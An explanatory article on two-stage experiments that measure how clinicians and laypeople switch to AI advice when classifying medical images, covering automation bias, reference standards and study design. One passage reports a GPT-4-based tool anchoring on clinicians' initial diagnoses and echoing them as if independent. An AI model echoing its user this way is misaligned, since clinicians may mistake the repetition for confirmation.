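# Measuring how people combine their own judgement with AI advice in medical image classification: the two-stage decision design

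## What a two-stage study of AI advice is

A two-stage study of AI advice is an experiment on how people use an AI system's output when they classify medical images. The participant looks at an image and gives an answer alone, then sees the system's answer for the same image and gives a final answer. Researchers compare the participant's two answers to see whether the advice changed the person's mind, and compare both with the correct diagnosis to see whether the change was for the better. The usual word for the participant is "reader", because radiologists speak of reading a scan. It applies to specialists, medical students and people with no training.

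Medical image classification means assigning an image to one of a fixed set of categories. For a photograph of a mole, the categories can be benign and malignant. For a knee X-ray, they can be the five grades of the Kellgren-Lawrence scale for osteoarthritis, from 0 to 4, which researchers may group into "absent" and "present". *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasound for Pancreatic Disorders* distinguishes classification from detection, which is finding a lesion in the image, and segmentation, which is tracing its outline. The AI system is typically a neural network, a program that has learned from a large set of labelled images to predict the label of a new one.

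### One trial, step by step

A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a dark patch on a patient's forearm. The border looks regular to her, and she answers "benign". The software stores this first answer before anything else appears. The screen then shows that the AI system classified the same photograph as "malignant". She looks again and gives her final answer, either keeping "benign" or changing to "malignant".

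Afterwards, researchers check her two answers and the AI's against the reference standard, the diagnosis that the study treats as correct. Here it is a pathologist's report on tissue from the lesion. Her first answer differed from the advice, so this trial is an initial disagreement. Because there are only two categories, either she or the AI must have been right at that point. The trial can therefore end in four ways.

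| | The biopsy finds cancer (the AI was right) | The biopsy finds no cancer (the AI was wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| She changes to "malignant" | She corrects a mistake | She gives up a right answer |
| She keeps "benign" | She passes up a correction | She holds on to a right answer |

If the AI's classification had also been "benign", she would probably have kept her answer, and researchers would have learned little about the advice's effect on her, except perhaps that it raised her confidence. Some studies therefore collect a confidence rating with each answer.

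Actual trials have more on the screen. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. In the session with AI, students first ticked the features they could see, such as bony outgrowths or a narrowed joint space, then chose a positive or negative diagnosis and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. A panel then opened with the AI's prediction, its certainty as a percentage, and a heatmap marking the regions of the X-ray that had counted most towards the prediction. Students could study this information before giving a final diagnosis and a second confidence rating. In the simpler disease-screening task in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants made a decision based on symptoms instead of images, saw the tool's diagnosis, and could then revise their decision.

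### The reference standard

A biopsy is among the firmest reference standards a study can have, but many images come without one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published guidance on testing software that helps clinicians read images. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists the possible bases for a reference standard: an established test such as a biopsy, the output of another device, a follow-up scan or examination, or the interpretation of reviewing clinicians. Under the guidance, clinicians who set the standard should not be the same people whose reading the study tests. The reference standard is also commonly called the "gold standard" or "ground truth", but both terms overstate the certainty of a standard set by a panel of experts.

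A weak reference standard is especially harmful in a study of advice, because the standard determines when the AI was right, and so whether a reader who followed it did well or badly. Baltay and colleagues point out that an AI system may learn from the labels in a public image archive, and researchers may then score the readers against labels from the same archive. If the archive systematically misses some cases of disease, the AI will tend to miss them too. Readers who agree with the AI on those cases are then scored as correct, while readers who spot the disease are scored as wrong. To measure this effect, Baltay and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once against the archive's labels and once against the grades of a radiologist and two radiology residents who had not seen those labels. Knee osteoarthritis is hard to classify as present or absent under any standard, because grade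 1 on the scale lies between healthy and diseased.

### Why the final answer is not enough

If the study had recorded only the dermatologist's final answer of "malignant", which matched the AI's, we could not tell whether she had thought so from the start or changed her mind after seeing the advice.

However many images a study uses, a high rate of agreement between a reader and an AI system may only mean that both are competent. If each is right on 90% of two-category images and their mistakes are independent, they will match on 82% of the images even if the reader never sees the AI's answers, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure the use of AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) draw on an argument by Schemmer and colleagues to object that agreement mixes cases in which the person recognised good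 advice with cases in which the person and the AI happened to give the same answer.

Accuracy also can't show whether the advice changed the reader's answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that in a task with two categories, a reader can only end up right by agreeing with correct advice or overriding incorrect advice. Every correct final answer therefore looks like good use of the AI, even when the reader would have given the same answer without it.

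In a concurrent design, the advice is on the screen from the start, so participants give no first answer. Researchers can still compare readers who saw the advice with a separate group who did not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods. Where participants had given a first answer, the researchers took the cases in which it differed from the AI's recommendation and counted how often the participant accepted the recommendation. Where there was no first answer, they inferred acceptance from the two groups. For each case, they used the share of the no-AI group who disagreed with the recommendation to estimate how much change was possible, and the difference between the two groups' average decisions to estimate how much occurred. This gives a reasonable estimate for a group but does not show which individuals changed their minds. If the advice moves some readers towards the recommendation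 and others away from it, the two effects partly cancel in the average.

### Trust and reliance

These experiments measure reliance, the observable behaviour of using the AI's advice in the final answer. People often describe them as studies of trust in AI, but trust is an attitude towards the system, roughly the expectation that it will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

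Trust and reliance can differ in either direction. The dermatologist might rate the system highly on a questionnaire and still overrule it on this particular mole. Or, as Raees and Papangelis note, a person may have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), on financial advice, makes the same distinction. Researchers commonly treat trust as a precursor to reliance, but the two are not equivalent, and a study should measure them separately. Some researchers call the acceptance of advice "demonstrated trust", so a paper with "trust" in its title may measure only how many recommendations people accepted or rejected.

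Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The dermatologist has over-relied if she switched to "malignant" and the biopsy finds no cancer. She has under-relied if she stayed with "benign" and the biopsy finds cancer.

Researchers disagree about how much the first answer should matter to these labels. Imagine that the dermatologist and the AI both answer "benign", she keeps her answer, and the biopsy finds a melanoma. Her final answer matches wrong advice, so she has over-relied on the older definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. But she made the mistake before she saw any advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such trials and count only those in which the first answer and the advice differed. Under their approach,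 a reader over-relies only if she abandons a right answer, and under-relies only if she keeps a wrong one. This seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "reliance", but researchers can use it only if they recorded a first answer.

A reader can also score well without relying on AI advice appropriately. If an AI system is right on 95 images out of 100, a reader who accepts all its advice will be right on 95 too, without having weighed any of it. Raees and Papangelis describe this as merely complying with the system. They favour a definition that requires the reader to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

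### Where the design comes from

Before the sequence of answer, advice and revised answer was used with AI, psychologists developed it to study how people take advice from one another. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the arrangement now known as the judge-advisor system. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that they wanted to fill a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly looked at members with equal roles, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Neither covered people who consult a lawyer or a doctor but make the decision themselves. In the experiments, the person who makes the decision is the judge. The judge usually forms an opinion without outside influence, receives the advice, and then gives a final judgement,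 which lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from the rest of the social encounter.

This became the usual way to study advice in the laboratory. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles from 2006 to 2020 and describes a typical experiment that follows the same order. Participants answer a set of quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers whether they want it or not, and revise their estimates, all within minutes. Treffenstädt complains that many experiments reduce the advisor to computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier experiment.

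A weakness in the study of human advisors made the procedure easy to carry over to AI, because a machine could replace the advisor with hardly any change to the script. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) calls the judge-advisor arrangement very similar to AI-assisted decision-making, and Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, describe it as a classic framework that researchers on human-AI decisions have widely adopted. Psychologists often prefer numerical questions because the size of a judge's revision is informative. For example, a judge who first guesses 100 and then hears 200 can settle on 130. A reader who must choose between "benign" and "malignant" can only stay or switch, so that information is lost.

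Radiology arrived at the same order in a different way, through computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a medical image. *Opportunities and challenges of computer aided diagnosis in new millennium* dates systematic work on CAD to the University of Chicago in the early 1980s. In 1990 Chan and colleagues there showed that such a system could help clinicians identify microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. In 1998 the FDA approved the first CAD software for screening mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000. According to *Expanding Horizons*, the machine digitised the X-ray films with a laser, searched them for calcifications and masses, and took about six minutes for the four views of a standard examination.

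*The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* explains that the FDA required radiologists to review and interpret the images before seeing the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which pointed them to areas worth another look. The purpose was to catch oversights, which was the second radiologist's job in traditional double reading. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes CAD as a "second pair of eyes" in that radiologist's place, and software used after the human reading is therefore called a "second reader". The FDA guidance describes a "sequential" design for testing these devices that follows the same order as clinical use. The clinician interprets the image unaided and then, straight afterwards, interprets it again with the computer's marks on display.

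A CAD study and a present-day study of AI advice can thus look much alike to the clinician reading the images, but they grew out of different concerns. CAD marks a place on the image without giving a diagnosis, and the measures in the FDA guidance concern how accurately clinicians read with and without the device. Psychologists would ask whether a particular clinician deferred to a particular wrong mark.

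To find out whether people take correct advice and resist wrong advice, researchers need to know what each person thought before seeing it. Final answers and a comparison group are enough to show whether people classify more images correctly with an AI system than without. Raees and Papangelis give the need for a first answer as the reason why recent studies of appropriate reliance mostly use two stages. The first answer lets researchers calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the reader changes to the AI's answer. They can report it alongside the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the advice. Each reader also serves as their own comparison, on the same image and a moment apart, and the FDA guidance notes that the short gap minimises the variation within a single reader's judgements.

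## Deciding when the reader sees the AI's answer

Researchers can record a reader's first answer on each image before showing the AI's advice for it, or have readers work through all the images unaided and return to them with the AI some weeks later. They can also show the advice from the start, or show it to one group of readers and withhold it from another. They have to choose before collecting data, because later analysis cannot recover a first answer that nobody recorded.

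| Arrangement | What researchers can measure | What it costs | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, then advice, on each image | Agreement, switching, and whether each switch helped | Two answers per image, in one session | Readers may defend their first answer or give it carelessly, and they get a second look |
| All images unaided, then all again with AI | Accuracy and speed with and without AI, for the same reader and image | Two full sessions, weeks apart | Ordinary inconsistency between sessions looks like an effect of the advice |
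| Advice visible from the start | Agreement, and accuracy with right and wrong advice | One answer per image, in one session | The advice can steer the search, and the reader's own view remains unknown |
| Separate groups with and without AI | The average effect of the advice | More readers | Differences in skill between the groups look like an effect of the advice |

The FDA bases its advice on how clinicians will use the software. It suggests the sequential design if they consult the software only after their own reading, and a comparison of unaided and aided readings from separate sessions if they can consult it at any point. These recommendations are not binding, and they cover software that marks possible abnormalities, not software that gives a diagnosis. Most of the FDA's warnings about bias still apply to classification studies.

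### Getting an honest first answer

One of those warnings is that readers who know help is coming may "undercall" the unaided reading, reporting less than they would if it were their only chance. This makes the software look more useful than it is. In a study of switching, careless first answers also create false disagreements with the AI, and the reader then "switches" to an answer that a little more attention would have produced anyway.

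The FDA's remedy is to end some trials after the unaided reading. Researchers pick the images for these trials at random, separately for each reader, and tell the reader only after the first answer. Any first answer might be final, so readers have a reason to take every one seriously. Because the selection differs between readers, every image still gets an aided reading from at least one reader.

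The first answer also has to stay hidden from the AI. An ordinary image classifier receives only the image, but a chatbot may receive the clinician's opinion along with the case. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised version of the language model GPT-4 with 70 clinicians, who diagnosed written cases. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. The researchers describe this as the AI anchoring on the clinician. If the AI repeats the reader's answer, there are few initial disagreements to study, and the reader may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

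### Reading the images twice, weeks apart

In a cross-over design, each reader sees half the images unaided and half with AI, then switches the conditions in a second session, so practice and tiredness affect the aided and unaided readings equally. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between the sessions so that readers forget the images.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) followed this plan with nine radiologists and 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. The radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The three least experienced readers were certain that the marked spot was normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see the false alarm. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately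 experienced readers and was 19 both times among the most experienced. Average reading time fell from 179 seconds without the AI to 136 with it.

Researchers could pair readings from separate sessions and calculate something like a switch fraction, but it would be inflated. A radiologist who calls a vessel normal in March and suspicious in April may have followed the AI, or she may have read the scan differently that day. The FDA acknowledges that separate sessions add this kind of variability.

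In many studies, every reader completes the unaided session first. The 13 clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* diagnosed 100 ear images unaided, then all of them again with AI three months later. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used the same order with a gap of six weeks. *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* describes its design as a crossover, although everyone read unaided first, and required a gap of only seven days. When the aided session always comes second, any improvement from what readers learn between sessions is attributed to the AI.

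### Wrong advice without a first answer

Some striking results on misleading advice come from experiments that never asked readers for an unaided answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of breast images. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10, which were a training set, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

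| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With gaps this large, the wrong suggestions almost certainly misled people, including specialists. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. But the 60-point gap for the inexperienced group combines the harm done by wrong advice with the help given by correct advice. If these radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have been right 40% of the time, the two figures are reversed. Without unaided readings, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

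The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the researchers simulated the system, so the results describe how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and may not carry over to a real product. The researchers opened with a run of correct suggestions to make the system credible. A similar pattern appeared in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, also on mammography, where radiologists had a 78% chance of being right with a correct suggestion and a 72% chance of being wrong with an incorrect one.

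Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant received accurate advice on six X-rays and inaccurate advice on two, chosen at random for each participant. Because the same X-ray came with accurate advice for some participants and inaccurate advice for others, differences in difficulty between the X-rays can't explain the results. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

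Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it.

Gaube and colleagues also classified individual physicians. They called physicians "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate, which was true of 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected all the inaccurate advice. These classifications rest on two X-rays per person, with no diagnosis recorded before the physician saw the advice. A physician who would misread each X-ray half the time without advice has a one in four chance of misreading both, and would then count as susceptible even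 if the advice had no effect.

Showing the advice from the start may also change how people look at the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They looked at those images less often and more briefly. A reader who has to answer first will have searched the image at least once before the AI can influence where they look.

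Comparing separate groups of readers, one with AI and one without, gives an unaided baseline without asking anyone to answer twice. In the randomised trial *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022), trainees with AI considered slightly more possible diagnoses per case than those without it (2.09 against 1.95). Their accuracy dropped by 12.2% on cases where all three of the algorithm's suggestions were wrong. This design needs many readers, because two small groups can differ in skill before either sees advice.

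### How a first answer changes the reader

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two-stage and concurrent designs directly, with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray (the paper's "one-step workflow"). The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then revise them. Median experience was nine years in both groups.

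Everyone read the same 40 X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 possible findings, they estimated how likely it was, marked it as present or absent, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI gave a likelihood for each finding and put a red triangle next to those at 60% or above. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, who often disagreed, partly because the researchers had favoured difficult images.

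Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group, a small but statistically significant difference. Overall agreement is a poor measure of how much readers followed the AI here. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a reader who left every answer on the default "no" would also have matched it 89% of the time. On the flagged findings alone, one-step readers marked the finding as present in 71% of cases and two-step readers in 65%.

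The best evidence that the triangles influenced people comes from findings near the cut-off. A finding that the AI rates at 61% is hardly different from one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a triangle. One-step readers reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Two-step readers reported 25% and 40%. Since two-step readers gave almost all their answers before they saw any triangles, part of the jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The extra 13-point jump in the one-step group can be attributed to seeing the triangles early.

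The influence was weaker for flagged findings that needed immediate care. The two groups were at 67% and 65% for these findings, compared with 76% and 65% for the other flagged findings. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is only suggestive.

Two-step readers rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They changed 70 of 10,560, which the researchers put at 5% of the initial disagreements. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, at 90% for two-step readers and 91% for one-step readers, while the AI alone reached 94%. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, one-step readers were slightly more accurate than two-step readers when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

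The extra step did not make the task longer. The median time per image was 152 seconds in the one-step group and 139 in the two-step group, and the means were 189 and 191. But the fastest participant averaged little more than a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. Two-step readers often spent very little time on the AI's output, yet they agreed less that it made them faster, averaging 2.5 out of 7 against 4.2 in the one-step group.

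The results on confidence are mixed. Both groups gave about the same likelihoods for the findings they reported. In the questionnaire, however, one-step readers gave the AI more credit for raising their confidence (4.3, against 3.0 in the two-step group). They also found it useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% in the two-step group, although that difference could be due to chance.

Participants in both groups wanted a colleague's opinion on only about 1% of findings. But when they had reported something the AI had not flagged, one-step readers wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and two-step readers 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues infer that the one-step readers took the AI's view more seriously. That fits the other results, but some participants never asked for a second opinion, and in groups this small a few such people could account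 for much of the gap.

Researchers running a two-stage study need the reader's first answer to measure switching, but asking for it seems to make readers switch less. The 5% comes from radiologists who had just completed 33 answers and would have had to reopen them, so it is not an estimate of how often they would follow the AI if they could see its flags from the start.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that returning to a finished task takes effort, much like resuming work after an interruption. They also cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and feel more regret after a reversal, even when it improves the outcome. The two-step readers may instead have been using their normal judgement, while early flags biased the one-step readers towards the AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Separating them would require a third group who study the image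 unaided for a while but record no answer before seeing the AI's. This group would show whether the difference comes from looking first or from committing to an answer.

Results from other tasks are mixed. Of three earlier experiments with laypeople that Fogliato and colleagues cite, one found that asking for a provisional answer slightly improved performance, one found no difference, and one found less reliance on wrong advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians' final diagnoses matched the AI's more closely when they had answered first, which is the opposite of the veterinary result. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first (85%) and those who gave their own first (82%), though the first group did better on the final diagnosis and next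 steps.

The AI systems in the last two studies gave physicians written reasoning about a case. Giving a first answer might make people quick to dismiss a red triangle but more interested in an argument that addresses what they wrote, though this is a guess. A better test for imaging would have the same readers use both workflows. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* used this kind of design. Experienced readers interpreted each CT scan of the colon three times: unaided, with the computer's marks visible throughout, and with the marks shown only after an unaided reading (the "second reader" workflow). The researchers randomised the order and left at least a month between readings.

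### A second look without advice

Even if every first answer is sincere, people sometimes change their minds when they look at an image again. In a two-category task, a reader who changes an answer after disagreeing with the AI always ends up with the AI's answer, so the change counts as a switch whether or not the advice caused it. The control for this is to have readers look at the image and answer again without any AI advice in between. Many two-stage studies, including that of Fogliato and colleagues, have no such control. In their study, five of the 70 revisions must have moved away from an answer that the AI shared, so advice can't be the only reason people revised.

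Earlier studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) recognised this problem. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* acknowledges that radiologists might do better on a second viewing because they remember the mammogram. The researchers expected little bias from this, since the radiologists read quickly and remembering an image would not necessarily make their answers more accurate. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray unaided and then with software in the same session, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for repeated exposure.

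*Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) did include the control. Trainee doctors at two Korean hospitals examined patients with suspicious skin lesions, took photographs and recorded a diagnosis. For 144 cases, they then uploaded a photograph to an AI system, saw its three most likely diagnoses and a malignancy score, and could revise their diagnosis. For the other 141, they reviewed the photographs and answered again without the AI.

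With the AI, the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 46.5% to 58.3%. With only the second look, it rose from 46.1% to 51.8%. These figures suggest that almost half of the 12-point improvement would have happened without the AI. Without the control group, all of it would have looked like an effect of the AI. But the sample is too small to make the estimate reliable, since both the control group's rise and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The groups were also not well matched. The researchers allocated patients by odd or even ID number, and the least experienced doctors saw more of the patients in the AI group.

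The rate at which readers switch to the AI's answer needs this correction too. Suppose that readers switch in 12% of initial disagreements when they see the AI's answer, and in 5% when it stays hidden and they look at the image again. The advice then accounts for about 7 percentage points of the switching. The baseline has to come from trials in which the first answer differed from the hidden advice. Readers probably change their minds most often on difficult images, where they are also most likely to disagree with the AI, so the rate across all images would be too low a baseline.

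A simpler option is to ask readers why they changed an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents' reasons for changing their BI-RADS category split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and "other or unclear". The last group may include changes that a second look alone would have produced, but people do not always know what changed their mind.

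The FDA's randomly chosen unaided trials can't show how often readers change their answers on a second look without advice, because readers see those images only once. Researchers can measure this by waiting for the reader's first answer and then randomly assigning the image to a second look with or without advice. Each image assigned to no advice leaves one fewer for testing how that reader responds to advice, and a competent reader and a good AI system already disagree on few images at first.

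## Choosing the images, the readers and the AI's errors

The choices researchers make before a two-stage study begins affect how many initial disagreements it produces and how often readers then switch. A switch fraction of 30% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases, the AI's error rate and what the readers were told.

### The images

Cancer is so rare in breast screening that an ordinary set of 50 mammograms would probably contain none. Researchers therefore add diseased cases, often until they make up half the set, and this changes how people read the images. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists 758 screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In routine screening, the original radiologists caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study radiologists, reading the same mammograms without AI, caught 81% and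 correctly cleared 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became quicker to flag an image. The study radiologists also lacked the patient histories that the original radiologists had, which may explain part of the difference.

The AI used a threshold from ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer images than the study radiologists did. As a result, almost all the answers they changed in the later session with AI went from positive to negative. One reader changed 66 of 321 positive answers to negative, but only 2 of 437 negative answers to positive. For the other reader, the counts were 102 of 251 and 4 of 507. If the images had included a normal share of cancers, the radiologists would probably have flagged fewer of them, and fewer that the AI did not flag.

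People miss a high proportion of targets that seldom appear, as Kunar (2022) describes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. When disease is rare, readers' first answers therefore lean towards "no disease", and more of their disagreements with the AI will be cases in which it flags something they missed.

People change their answers more often on difficult images. In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, students changed their answer in 12% of trials on the 23 images that the expert panel could not classify as healthy or diseased, and in 7% of trials on the other 27. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the two readers withdrew 30% and 48% of their positive answers when they had rated the suspicion at 3 out of 5, but 3% and 10% when they had rated it at 4. Researchers can therefore raise the switch fraction by choosing harder images.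 But the reference standard is least reliable on the most ambiguous images, so it is hard to tell whether those switches helped.

### The AI and its errors

Researchers can invent the AI's answers, which gives them full control over its mistakes. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did this for 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer. The simulated AI raised a false alarm on eight X-rays and missed the cancer on four. The method depends on readers believing the cover story. One of the six radiologists suspected that the experiment was about their own behaviour, and the researchers excluded that person's data. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with general practitioners, the doctors knew that there was no real AI, which the researchers acknowledge may have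 affected the doctors' behaviour.

A compromise is to use a real system's answers but choose images that give the desired error rate. Baltay and colleagues selected 35 X-rays that their AI had classified correctly and 15 that it had misclassified. Readers then see errors that a real system made, whereas an invented error can fall on an image that no system would get wrong.

Baltay and colleagues wanted an AI that was right 70% of the time because a near-perfect one would give students few chances to be misled, and students would probably ignore a very poor one. But the error rate affects the switch fraction even if readers respond to good and bad advice in the same way. Suppose that a reader classifies 50 images into two categories and is right on 70% of them unaided, whether or not the AI is right. In a disagreement, the reader switches half the time if the AI is right and a fifth of the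 time if it is wrong. On average, the results would be:

| Images the AI gets wrong | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Disagreements in which the AI is wrong | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 12 | 7 | 39% |
| 20 | 9 | 14 | 32% |

The reader is no more sceptical in the last row than in the first. There is simply less good advice to accept.

The effect of an AI error also depends on whether it is a miss or a false alarm. When Bernstein and colleagues' AI wrongly called an X-ray normal, the radiologists' rate of missed cancers on those images rose from 3% without AI to 33% with it. When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists' own false alarms rose from 51% to 86%. These figures are for the version in which the AI drew no box on the image and the radiologists believed that its results would stay on file. The radiologists were already wrong about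 half the time on the false-alarm images without AI, so although the two increases were similar (30 and 35 percentage points), their correct answers fell by roughly 70% with the AI's false alarms and roughly 30% with its misses. These are rough estimates because the study had only five radiologists and held separate sessions with and without AI.

Readers also resist some false alarms better than others. In the mammography study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Readers may also rely less on a system that raises many alarms. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, experts caught significantly more abnormalities with software tuned to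 avoid false alarms, but not with software tuned to catch as much as possible. The researchers suggest that experts may have relied less on the second version because it made so many marks.

### An AI biased towards one disease

People can respond very differently to two AI systems with the same error rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested this with 46 adults in the UK, who read lists of symptoms and decided whether each fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers trained one AI on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data with 95% of the cold and influenza cases removed. This class imbalance made the second AI diagnose dengue too often.

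On new cases, the balanced AI was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%. But for the experiment, the researchers drew 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each, so participants saw both AIs be right half the time. Each participant completed 60 two-stage trials with each AI, in random order.

| Average across participants | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 55% | 12% |
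| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 42% | 25% |

The researchers suggest that participants noticed the unbalanced AI's systematic errors and stopped following its advice. But the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, so a dengue diagnosis would have looked implausible whatever people thought of the AI. The unbalanced AI's trials also included more dengue cases. The experiment therefore can't fully separate a loss of confidence in the AI from doubt about that diagnosis.

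The researchers also looked for base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common a condition is. Before seeing advice, participants correctly chose dengue less often than a cold, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold, even though the instructions described colds as more common. The unbalanced AI's advice then doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold, relative to the change after the balanced AI's advice.

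Over the session, participants using the unbalanced AI also became more likely to choose dengue in their first answers. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it needs confirmation. If the result holds, first answers late in a session already reflect the AI's earlier advice. This influence would make readers disagree with the AI less often, and the switch fraction would not measure it.

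### The readers and their instructions

Laypeople are cheaper than clinicians and can complete many more trials, but they may respond to advice differently. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin-lesion images as benign or malignant. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which 244 people, mostly without expertise, classified works of art. The AI was wrong in five of the 24 trials in both experiments. The art participants switched 31% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, compared with 10% for the dermatologists. They gave up a correct first answer 33% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 15% for the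 dermatologists. Expertise could plausibly explain these differences, but Liu points out that the tasks also differed.

Lay participants also need a task they can do. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, taught theirs to recognise a few example masses, which the researchers had pasted onto healthy mammograms. This task is very different from a radiologist's.

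Feedback after each case lets readers learn how good the AI is, so the switch fraction may drift during the session. Without feedback, they can judge the AI mainly by how often it agrees with them. Feedback can also change the first answers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 users of a crowdsourcing app looked for cancerous white blood cells without AI advice. They received feedback on one image in three. In every condition, 20% of the remaining images showed a cancerous cell. When 20% of the feedback images also showed cancerous cells, participants missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the non-cancerous ones. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, participants missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

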